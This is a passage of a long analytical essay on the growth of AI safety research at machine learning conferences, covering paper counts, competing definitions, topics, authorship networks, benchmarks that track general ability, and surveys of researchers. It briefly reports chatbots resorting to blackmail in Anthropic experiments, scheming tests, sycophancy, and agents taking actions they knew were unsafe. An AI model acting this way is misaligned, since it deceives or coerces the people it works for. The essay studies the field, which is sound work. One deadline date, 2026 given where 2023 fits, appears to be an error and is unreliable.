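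The uncertainty affects the growth rate most. Silva and Oduro report that the share after the second stage is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower than after the first in every year. They take this as a sign that the trend is real, and in percentage points it is. But adding 1.5 points to the shares for the first and last years gives a rise from about 2% to about 8%, which is fourfold rather than 13-fold. The 13-fold figure depends on the model having correctly rejected most of the candidates from the early years.

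AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout, and Silva and Oduro found that safety passed it in 2025, by 1,282 papers to 1,213. A few doubtful labels could reverse that 69-paper lead. The lead is much more secure at the seven venues that don't specialise in ethics, where they counted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

### What the definition leaves out

There is no official definition of which papers count as AI safety research. ETO explains in *how we define ai safety tools* that it had to write its own for a public tracker of AI research. Analysts at CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, labelled articles by hand, refined the definition where it was hard to apply, and built a classifier from their labels.

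Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition, close to the one AI companies use to decide which dangers should make them hold back a model. It covers work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. A robustness paper counts as safety if it is about language models or agents, but as reliability if it is about an ordinary image classifier. A paper on social bias in a chatbot usually counts as ethics.

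Much of the field's earlier work is therefore not counted as safety. Safe exploration and distributional shift were two of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but many papers on them would be classified as reliability or general machine learning. So would most of the adversarial-example papers that filled the 2019 ICLR workshop.

A broader definition gives quite different totals. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 venues and kept those containing at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed the irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

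By this count, there were nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers over the whole period, while Silva and Oduro counted nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. The collections also differ because Roytburg and Miller included some workshop papers and did not yet have the 2025 NeurIPS and ICML papers.

Silva and Oduro could compare the two definitions directly because 4,317 papers appeared in both collections. Their first-stage model's labels matched Roytburg and Miller's for 81% of the ethics papers but only 27% of the 1,882 safety papers. The model classed another 31% of the safety papers as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Some of the disputed papers were about "conservative" reinforcement learning, a term that sounds related to safety but often means only that an algorithm avoids overestimating rewards.

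The broad definition is useful for measuring how much research could help make AI systems dependable. The narrow one is better for judging whether conferences have accepted concerns once discussed mainly on the forums, though it still includes many papers whose authors may never have thought about those concerns.

### Who wrote the papers

The July count also looked at how many safety papers came from the organised safety community. It searched the first page and acknowledgements of each paper for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, a thank-you or a passing mention.

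In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a group on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the researchers could retrieve had one, or 16%. Nine papers are too few for a useful comparison, but the other years show the same decline. About 600 papers had a link across all eight years, so roughly 450 of the 1,329 safety papers from before 2026 had one, or about a third.

The organised community was still publishing more than ever. Everyone else had simply grown faster.

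The search covered only a fixed list of organisations and did not include the full text of papers, so it missed some affiliations, about 10% by the researchers' estimate. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only slightly, to about 17%.

Which organisation comes first depends on how one counts. If each paper belongs only to the group that led it, the leaders are:

- MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, with 48 papers
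- Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46
- Google DeepMind, with 42

If any author's affiliation counts, the companies dominate, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

The first ranking is somewhat unfair to the companies. A company counted as the leader only if its own staff led the paper, while MATS could count as the leader because of an acknowledgement. The researchers also say that their model credited organisations that aren't companies too readily, including Mila for some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. The second ranking favours the companies, since a paper counts for DeepMind even if only one of its authors works there and ten are from universities.

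Authors thanked Open Philanthropy far more often than any other charitable funder. They thanked it in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute, though 120 is only about 5% of the safety papers. Open Philanthropy had also sponsored the 2016 workshop in Barcelona, when the main conferences had hardly any safety research.

Of the 20,690 people in Roytburg and Miller's collection of safety and ethics papers, 78% had written only one of them, so many authors seem to work on the subject only briefly. Some were newcomers who had not had time to write a second paper, and others were probably students who left research. Even so, the figure makes it seem unlikely that a small, closed community writes most of the literature.

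Among authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of co-author links joined people in the same category (safety, ethics or mixed). This is partly a result of their method, because a safety paper written by two people counts towards classifying both of them as safety researchers.

### Why the number jumped between 2023 and 2024

The share of safety papers nearly tripled in one year, from 1.5% to 4.2% at the three largest conferences and from 1.5% to 4.0% at the ten venues. The conferences' growth can't explain a rise in share. A general surge of concern about AI's effects on people is also an unlikely explanation, because ethics research would have surged too.

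The most obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Within months, researchers had a capable system that they could question, attack and try to correct. Companies also began to release large language models whose weights anyone could download, so university groups could retrain the models or study their internals. Safety researchers no longer had to rely on grid worlds or theorems. They could measure how often they tricked a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, with and without a defence, which is the kind of experiment reviewers like.

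The dates fit after allowing for publication time. NeurIPS required full papers by 6 May 2026 for its December meeting, seven months later. Papers for ICLR 2023 were already under review when ChatGPT appeared, and authors submitting to ICML 2023 had only about two months to react. 2024 was the first year that all three conferences could fully reflect the change.

The public warnings about AI could also explain the jump, since they fit the same dates. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May several leading researchers and company heads signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Silva and Oduro link the jump to accounts that place the institutional rise of AI safety in 2023. Only one of the relevant deadlines, ICML's in January, fell between ChatGPT's release and the open letter,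 so even separate totals for each conference would do little to distinguish the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings.

The papers' topics are weak evidence against the warnings as the main cause. Only 28 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers are mainly about controlling untrusted AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons, the subjects closest to what the signatories feared. The warnings could still have contributed indirectly. A researcher who already wanted to study attacks on chatbots may have found it easier to call this work "safety" once famous colleagues were using the word on television.

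Charitable funding is easier to assess, at least as a direct cause. The three conferences accepted 1,114 safety papers in 2024 and 2025. About 450 papers from before 2026 have a known link. Even if all of them had appeared in those two years, about 60% of the 1,114 would have no such link, so the organised safety community can't have staffed or paid for most of the increase. It may have helped in ways that acknowledgements don't record, such as running workshops, building tests that others used or training students who later moved on. The list covers only safety funders, so it doesn't measure whether ordinary government grants or company budgets shifted towards the subject.

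The remaining possibility is that researchers went on doing much the same work under a more fashionable name. Silva and Oduro's second stage should catch the crudest form of this relabelling, in which an author adds a sentence about safety to an unrelated paper. If that had become common, the share of safety candidates failing the second stage should have risen. Judging by the gap between the two stages, it seems to have fallen from about three quarters in 2020 to about a fifth in 2025.

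The models read only titles and abstracts, so they would miss a more thorough relabelling. An author who rewrites the abstract around safety can make safety look like the paper's main goal, whatever the experiments are.

Work can also be relabelled without any change in the researcher's views, because Silva and Oduro's definition depends on which system a paper studies. Under their rules, a 2021 paper on altering images to fool a classifier is reliability research, while a 2024 paper by the same person on altering prompts to fool a chatbot is safety research, even though the skills and much of the mathematics may be the same. Part of the jump therefore reflects the move of machine learning as a whole to language models.

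The increase can still be meaningful. Work on fooling chatbots may do more to prevent serious harm than work on fooling image classifiers, and the author may well have switched for that reason. But the jump doesn't measure how many researchers were won over to AI safety.

Chatbots probably explain more of the rise than anything else, because they gave researchers something new to study, suited the conferences' standards and brought existing work within the definition of safety. How much the warnings added is unknown. Relabelling would be the easiest explanation to test with existing data. Silva and Oduro's first stage also labelled reliability papers, so one could check whether the share of reliability papers fell as the share of safety papers rose. A better test would be to look up what the researchers behind the 370 safety papers from 2024 were publishing in 2021.

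## What the accepted papers study and what they leave out

Most accepted safety papers study one of three subjects. Of the 2,182 that Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences, 761 are mainly about interpretability, 422 about red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) and 398 about alignment training, which includes learning from human preferences. Together, these three groups make up 72% of the papers.

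Few accepted papers study the dangers that dominate public debate. Fourteen are mainly about scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. Another 11 test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. Two are about control, or limiting the damage an AI could do if it tried to cause harm, and one is about biological risk.

The July 2026 count of the three largest conferences used similar topics but got rather different numbers.

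| Main topic | Ten venues, 2020 to 2025 | Three largest conferences, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (35%) | 657 (28%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (19%) | 286 (12%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18%) | 457 (20%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (6%) | 298 (13%) |
| Safeguards, such as filters | 124 (6%) | 199 (9%) |
| Scalable oversight | 113 (5%) | 164 (7%) |
| General tests for harmful or untrustworthy output | 91 (4%) | No such category |
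| Agent foundations | 37 (2%) | 27 (1%) |
| Scheming and deception | 14 (0.6%) | 34 (1.5%) |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 11 (0.5%) | 55 (2.4%) |
| Control | 2 (0.1%) | 9 (0.4%) |
| Biological risk | 1 (0.05%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Everything else | 81 (4%) | 139 (6%) |

Some of the differences between the two counts are only about labels. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness together make up 25% of the papers in each count, so the two language models seem to have distinguished attack from defence differently.

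Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk account for 28 papers (1.3%) in Silva and Oduro's count and 101 (4.3%) in the July count. About 43% of the papers in the July count are from 2026, a year that Silva and Oduro left out, and the July researchers found that work on scheming and dangerous capabilities had grown from almost nothing. They also had no category for general tests of harmful output, so they may have counted some of those papers as dangerous-capability tests.

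A few labelling errors could change counts this small substantially. If a model mislabelled one in a hundred of Silva and Oduro's papers, that would be 22 papers, nearly as many as the four rare topics have between them. The two counts also differ on the early years. Silva and Oduro put more than half of the 2020 papers under interpretability and related work, while the July researchers found that adversarial robustness was the largest topic until 2023. But in both counts, a handful of technical subjects account for most of the papers.

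Interpretability leads partly because Silva and Oduro counted as safety research any study that gives general insight into how models reason, even if it uses a toy model. A paper like the one on grokking would therefore count. Fashion has probably helped too. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the steps a network performs, "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave more lighthearted reasons for academics' interest, listing free pizza alongside students' need for advisers and funders' need for people to fund.

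### What the papers use as evidence

Silva and Oduro also recorded what kinds of method and evidence each abstract described. A paper could have several.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
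| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

This is to be expected of conferences that reward thorough experiments, since automated tests are cheap to run and other researchers can repeat them. Many questions also don't require human subjects. Nanda and colleagues, for example, didn't need any to explain how a small network does addition.

Other safety questions require evidence about people or systems in use, and a lack of such evidence is harder to defend for these questions. Scalable oversight is about how people can supervise systems that know more than they do, and whether a safeguard works depends partly on the people who operate it. Raji and Dobbe criticised the 2016 agenda on these grounds, citing the Uber test car whose operator was looking at a phone. By 2025, fewer than one safety paper in 100 drew on a system in use.

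Of the safety papers, 246 (11%) mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. The share of safety papers that do so barely changed as the field grew. Silva and Oduro did not count a mention of catastrophic risk, such as human extinction, or of "harmful content" on its own, so abstracts among the other 89% may still mention these.

The rate also varies by topic, from 2% for interpretability to 22% for red-teaming and 46% for audits. There are enough interpretability papers to pull down the average, but leaving them out would raise it only to about 16%. Most abstracts describe what a model does, using words such as "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules), without saying who might get hurt.

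### Did the older concerns get lost?

Much of the early writing on AI safety was about powerful systems that deceive people, resist shutdown or take control. These counts alone don't show whether researchers gave up those concerns to get their papers into conferences.

The main conferences had hardly any papers on deception or loss of control to begin with, and Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided extreme scenarios in 2016. The number of papers on scheming has risen since then, but the counts show that these subjects remained a small part of a field that grew very quickly.

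One explanation is that conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for scheming. He told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and compared this to a three-year wait in any other field. Apollo released its best-known scheming tests in December 2024 on its own website and as a preprint. In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on its website in which chatbots acting as office assistants sometimes resorted to blackmail. Even in interpretability, some of the most influential work, including "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021), by Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and colleagues, first appeared as web articles.

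Delay alone can't explain the gap. Safety papers roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so a topic that always reached conferences a year late would have about half as many papers as it otherwise would. Doubling Silva and Oduro's count of 28 papers gives 56, which is still less than 3% of the total.

A better explanation is that many authors never submit. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't be "standing around writing". Adam Gleave of FAR.AI thought researchers had less incentive to submit to conferences when their reputations depended mostly on attention online. Testing for dangerous capabilities also requires access to the strongest models, which academics often lack.

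Company policy also affects which research gets published, on companies' own websites as much as at conferences. According to Transformer, DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts, mostly for how they would look. People avoided some projects because they doubted they could publish the results. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks.

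Neither count covers preprints or websites, so they don't measure how much work on scheming is published elsewhere. Work published there may not get independent review, though. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on scheming to the attempts to teach apes language 50 years ago, when enthusiastic researchers read too much into what they saw. Its authors worry that the same may happen with scheming, because a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expect AI to behave this way writes the papers. Independent review would be especially useful for scheming, which is among the subjects that appear least at conferences.

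The counts may also miss concerns that authors left out of their abstracts, since the language models were given only titles and abstracts. This has certainly happened, for example with the 2017 paper on human preferences by Christiano and colleagues. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write in *What Is AI Safety?* that two papers could report similar experiments, and only one might present them as a way to prevent harm from future systems.

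This is a good reason not to judge researchers' concerns by their abstracts. It is a weaker explanation for the missing topics, because researchers who test whether a model schemes will usually say so in the abstract. Silva and Oduro plan to reclassify a sample of papers using the full text. Comparing the introductions with the abstracts would show how many authors kept an older motive but left it out of the abstract.

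Some tests for dangerous capabilities may also have appeared in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, which Silva and Oduro left out. The July researchers seem to have left it out too, since all the papers they counted in 2024 came from the three main programmes.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents. It includes much of MIRI's early work, such as its research on how to design an agent that accepts correction. Another typical question is what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own code. The agent might want its new version to keep the same goal, but it can't easily predict the behaviour of something more capable than itself.

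This subject accounted for about six of the 34 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found for 2020 (17.6%) and about eight of the 1,282 they found for 2025 (0.6%). Its share fell because the number of papers on other safety subjects grew.

Agent foundations research fits the conference format badly. Reviewers look for a thorough evaluation, and a paper about an agent that no one can build has no experiments to report. It can offer a proof instead, as Turner and colleagues did with their theorem on power. But much of the work comes before that stage, while researchers are still looking for the right definitions. "Risks from Learned Optimization" introduced several ideas that researchers still use, but it had no experiment or theorem and would have been hard to score on the usual review form.

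Poor fit may not be the only reason these conferences accept few papers on agent foundations. Few people may work on the subject, or they may see no reason to submit. Acceptance counts can't separate these explanations, but rejections could help. ICLR publishes the reviews of papers it rejects, so someone could check how many such papers it received and what the reviewers objected to.

Some safety researchers would not regret the decline. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) concluded that "alignment theory", meaning chains of abstract argument about how trained systems will behave, had been a counterproductive guide for machine learning research. They accepted that speculation had helped identify possible problems, including the one about correction.

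### The divide between safety and ethics

Among authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of co-author links overall were within a single camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

These three figures are consistent if every co-authorship link falls within safety, within ethics or between the two. For every 100 links within safety, there would be 77 within ethics and 36 between the two, so 177 of 213 links, or 83%, would stay within one field. If the same people had ignored the divide when choosing co-authors, only about half of the links would have stayed within one field, so the separation is quite large.

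However, the calculation has no third group for authors who used terms from both fields, and by Roytburg and Miller's own keyword count, 51% of these authors had. If the 83% figure excludes them, it omits the people most likely to connect the two fields. If it assigns each of them to the nearer field, many of the researchers presented as divided have worked on both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the camps is fragile because it depends on very few people. To test this, they built null models, which show what to expect from chance. In one, they kept everyone's co-authors the same but shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

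The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two camps in the real network, and on 52.9% when the labels are shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have very many co-authors, and has nothing to do with safety or ethics. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduces the share to zero. Roytburg and Miller present this as a sign of fragility, but the same happens in the shuffled network.

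Co-authorship chains give better evidence that the safety and ethics camps are far apart. Only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp are connected by five or fewer co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the camp labels are shuffled. But the share is even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%, so part of the distance seems to come from ethics being a scattered field.

Roytburg and Miller report that some ethics researchers think talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, while some engineers complain that ethics researchers ask for things such as justice without explaining how to build them. The share of conference space given to ethics offers little support for the first complaint, since it stayed roughly the same across the ten venues while safety grew. Ethics papers might have grown faster without competition from safety,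 though, and papers are a poor measure of money or public attention.

About two thirds of ethics papers appear at machine learning and language conferences, as do nearly all safety papers. But almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy, according to Silva and Oduro. Research on governance, or on giving affected people a say, is much more common at the specialist ethics meetings, which published only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers.

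Silva and Oduro were specifically concerned with racism against Black people. Eight of the safety papers mention race, but none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro argue that people in AI safety treat a harm as a catastrophe or as mere bias depending on whom it affects rather than how severe it is.

They acknowledge that some of this result comes from their definitions, which put most work on social bias in language models under ethics. They therefore also checked how abstracts described racial harm, regardless of the paper's category. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms.

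Their best examples involve methods meant to make AI safer. Several studies found that toxic-language filters or alignment training can inadvertently harm users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. The authors presented this work as ethics research, so someone who reads only safety papers could easily miss the harm. This doesn't show that safety researchers are indifferent to it, since authors choose their own labels and audiences.

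### What should count as AI safety?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the boundary itself is a mistake. They compare three ideas of what AI safety is. The first includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The second includes only work on catastrophes from future systems. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that looks for hazards in things like aircraft and estimates their likelihood.

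They prefer the broad definition for two reasons. It explains why such different projects belong together, whereas the other two definitions exclude work that everyone regards as central. One leaves out most interpretability research, because it concerns current models, and the other leaves out arguments about whether agents would seek power, because they are not engineering. They also expect a broad field to prevent more harm, because the same fault can cause both small and large problems. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material.

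Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad field need not neglect catastrophes, because work on them would still get priority if it prevented more harm than the alternatives.

That assumes people can compare the merits fairly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that already exist, so reviewers could favour present harms because they can measure them, even if a future one would be worse. But a narrow definition doesn't solve this problem, since Silva and Oduro used one and still found only 28 papers on the four subjects closest to catastrophe.

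The measured growth also depends on the definition. The share of accepted papers at the ten venues that deal with safety or ethics rose 2.4-fold, from 5.1% in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025, compared with a 13-fold rise for safety alone.

Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reached a similar position in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 papers. They sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and others covered poor monitoring, unsafe exploration and attacks. Only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that tying safety to existential risk drives away researchers who approach the subject differently, misleads the public about the work, and makes people who doubt that risk resist sensible precautions.

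The review's search method partly determined its findings. It covered AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of work on noisy data by people who may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. It excluded the forums, where most of the discussion of existential risk took place, and its search ended on 1 November 2023, just before safety papers became common at the main conferences. The review is good evidence that a large body of useful safety research doesn't depend on any view about extinction, but it can't show how important existential risk is to people who call their field AI safety.

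### Benchmarks that mostly measure ability

If 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, it matters what those metrics measure. Ren and colleagues tested what some of the most popular safety benchmarks measure. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general improvement in AI as progress on safety. Hendrycks, who had urged safety researchers to build benchmarks, came up with the idea for the study.

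They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the tests on the same scale, arranged the scores in a table B with one row for each model, and found PC₁, the direction in which the models differ most. Each model then gets a single number:

capabilities score = (its row of B) · PC₁.

This is a weighted sum of the 12 results, with more weight on the tests that best separate the models. It captured about 71% of the variation between them. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Ordinary tests of ability correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark at that level adds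 little new information. The researchers called correlations below 40% low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in oversight research) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
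| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

"Safetywashing" found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined, including ETHICS by Hendrycks and others, correlated highly with models' general capabilities. A developer could raise these scores simply by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on some other benchmarks because they were more sycophantic and knew more about weapons.

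The results for calibration show how this can happen. The Brier score, a common measure, combines the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy with how uncertain its answers are. In a simple version where answers are either right or wrong, suppose one model gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model seems better calibrated. Across chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

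These figures don't show that half of all safety papers are safetywashing, because many researchers test a method by comparing the same model before and after applying it. General ability stays roughly constant in such a comparison, so even the Brier score can be informative. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that the practice will last. They found that Google DeepMind had reported one bias test as a safety result, although the test's creators had included it only for comparison.

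The study suggests three reasons why capability work gets a safety label: readers assume that anything from a well-known safety team is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. All three are plausible, but the study measured benchmarks, not motives, so its results don't show how common they are.

Readers raised other objections when the authors summarised the study in a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. One pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. If developers began removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, the correlation for the weapons-knowledge benchmark would change. One of the study's authors agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and do not show cause, but still considered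 them a practical way to start asking which problems will remain as models improve.

Another reader noticed that a correlation doesn't measure the size of the improvement. If every model scores between 70% and 71%, the ranking may match general ability perfectly, but the difference would be too small to advertise as a breakthrough. The author largely accepted this too.

The 40% threshold is also rough. With 26 models, an observed correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value from about zero to nearly 70%, even before allowing for several models having come from the same developers. This uncertainty hardly affects the benchmarks above 80%, but it makes those near the threshold hard to classify.

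The study's attack on alignment theory is less convincing than its measurements. Ren and colleagues set out verbal arguments for and against most of the research areas they covered, and argued that the correlations were hard to guess from those arguments. But they did not ask theorists to predict the correlations and then check the predictions. Theorists were also often concerned with systems far more capable than the 26 in the sample, and the forum post warns that a benchmark may miss how a safety property differs from general ability.

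Later work supports the general worry about benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. Safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked the models quite differently. On one version of BBQ, a test of social bias, the ranking was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. That version is often the only bias test whose results companies report when they release a model. A low correlation with general ability is therefore not enough to show that a benchmark measures safety, since two benchmarks can both meet that condition and still disagree about which model is safer.

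The results may be different for agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, describes early evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. In several benchmarks, agents also recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. If that early evidence about capability holds, developers can't improve their scores on these tests just by making models more capable.

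## What acceptance did for the field's standing

Reviewers can accept a safety paper on its merits and still think little of the field. The field's standing is harder to observe, but anyone can check some signs of it, such as what researchers say in surveys, whether conferences list safety or alignment as a subject, which papers win awards, who gets academic posts and what students want to work on.

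### What researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. It asks them how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share who wanted it prioritised more rose from 49% of 167 respondents in 2016 to 68% of 263 in 2022 and 70% of 1,329 in 2023.

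The rise between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be sampling error. Allowing for the small samples, it was probably between 10 and 28 points. The change from 2022 to 2023 could easily be sampling error.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a similar survey that other researchers ran in 2019. Of the 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors invited, 524 took part. As in 2022, 68% wanted safety to have more priority, but the 2019 survey defined safety more broadly, including any work on making AI "more robust, more trustworthy" or better at doing what its operator intends, so the match may be a coincidence.

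AI Impacts also defined safety research fairly broadly, as any research aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, so a researcher who worried only about discrimination could have asked for more of it. In 2023, half the respondents saw an extra example about bias, but it made no difference to the answers.

The comparison with "now" also makes the trend harder to interpret, because by October 2023 governments and companies were paying much more attention to safety than a year earlier. People whose idea of the right amount had stayed the same should have become less likely to ask for more, so support could have grown even if the figure stayed flat.

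AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a response rate of 15% for the 2023 survey, and some of those who didn't respond refused on principle. Tom Dietterich, who had helped organise the first ICML reliability workshop, declined after reading the survey. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective.

AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that few people quit the survey after starting it. The median probability given for human extinction or something similar was 5% both among respondents who had thought little about the effects of very advanced AI and among everyone else. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the sample, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich, who objected to the questions themselves. AI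 Impacts varied the wording and got medians of 5% or 10%, but every version mentioned extinction, so these results can't show what people would have said if it hadn't been mentioned.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", without suggesting any answers. Of the 3,718 answers, collected in the summer of 2024, 3.4% were about existential risk and 4.0% about alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

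The two teams also dispute each other's methods. For the same survey, O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts reports 4%. The researchers invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it, and they kept 4,260 responses. The 7.6% rate is based on everyone who started, and the 4% rate on the responses the researchers kept.

The two surveys' findings are easier to reconcile than their methods, because researchers can want more safety research without ranking extinction as their top concern. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any of the other ten scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario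 Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI experts suffer from selection and framing effects, and both of these surveys do.

### Subject areas, tracks and awards

NeurIPS (2020) listed "AI Safety" among the subject areas that authors could choose for their papers, under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning" with fairness and privacy. Program chairs rely on these subject areas to find suitable reviewers.

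The category may have been new. Packt Hub's (2019) summary of the previous year's topics has no heading for social aspects, though a news summary is weak evidence. The 2020 call for papers also required authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, which earlier calls had not done, as a LessWrong user called Ofer pointed out. The organisers were evidently thinking more about social consequences in general, and may have included safety as one of several social concerns.

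Conference organisers often group AI safety with ethics, though authors in the two fields may seldom write together. AIES, an ethics conference that first met in February 2018 alongside AAAI, invited papers on "value alignment" and "controlling AI" as well as fairness and the effects of AI on work. ICLR has listed "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" among its topics, and one of the subject areas for its 2026 conference was "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations".

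AAAI, the broader AI conference, went further and in July 2022 announced a separate track on "Safe and Robust AI" for its 2023 meeting (AAAI, 2022). Its *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* described the track as new and warned that the shortcomings of AI systems could cause "catastrophic failures", but its examples of AI use were ordinary ones such as medicine and robotics.

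The track's name then changed, much as the names of the early workshops had. The following year's track, announced in AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* (2023), added "Responsible." AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* (2024) followed a year later, and AAAI published that track's papers as a separate issue of its proceedings. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* (2025) repeated the track for 2026. Language Log's *Alignment* quotes the wording, which would have fit in on the forums: as people build more capable systems, it becomes "crucial to ensure" that the systems' goals and actions fit human values.

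A separate track gives alignment papers a recognised place at a conference, and probably reviewers who know the subject. It could also isolate them, since general machine learning researchers who read only the main track may never see them.

Awards are a stronger sign of approval than acceptance, but there are few of them. One alignment researcher wrote on the forums in 2024 that about a third of that year's best papers at ICML were relevant to safety or alignment. Safety papers made up 4.2% of those accepted at the three largest conferences that year, so at first sight their share of awards was about eight times their share of acceptances.

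That comparison isn't fair, however, because the forum writer counted anything "safety-relevant", while the 4.2% comes from a narrower definition. A conference also gives so few best-paper awards that reclassifying one or two would change the fraction a good deal. Because a small committee chooses the winners, the claim is reasonable evidence that senior people at ICML did not hold a safety motive against a paper, but little evidence about ordinary reviewers.

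### Students and posts

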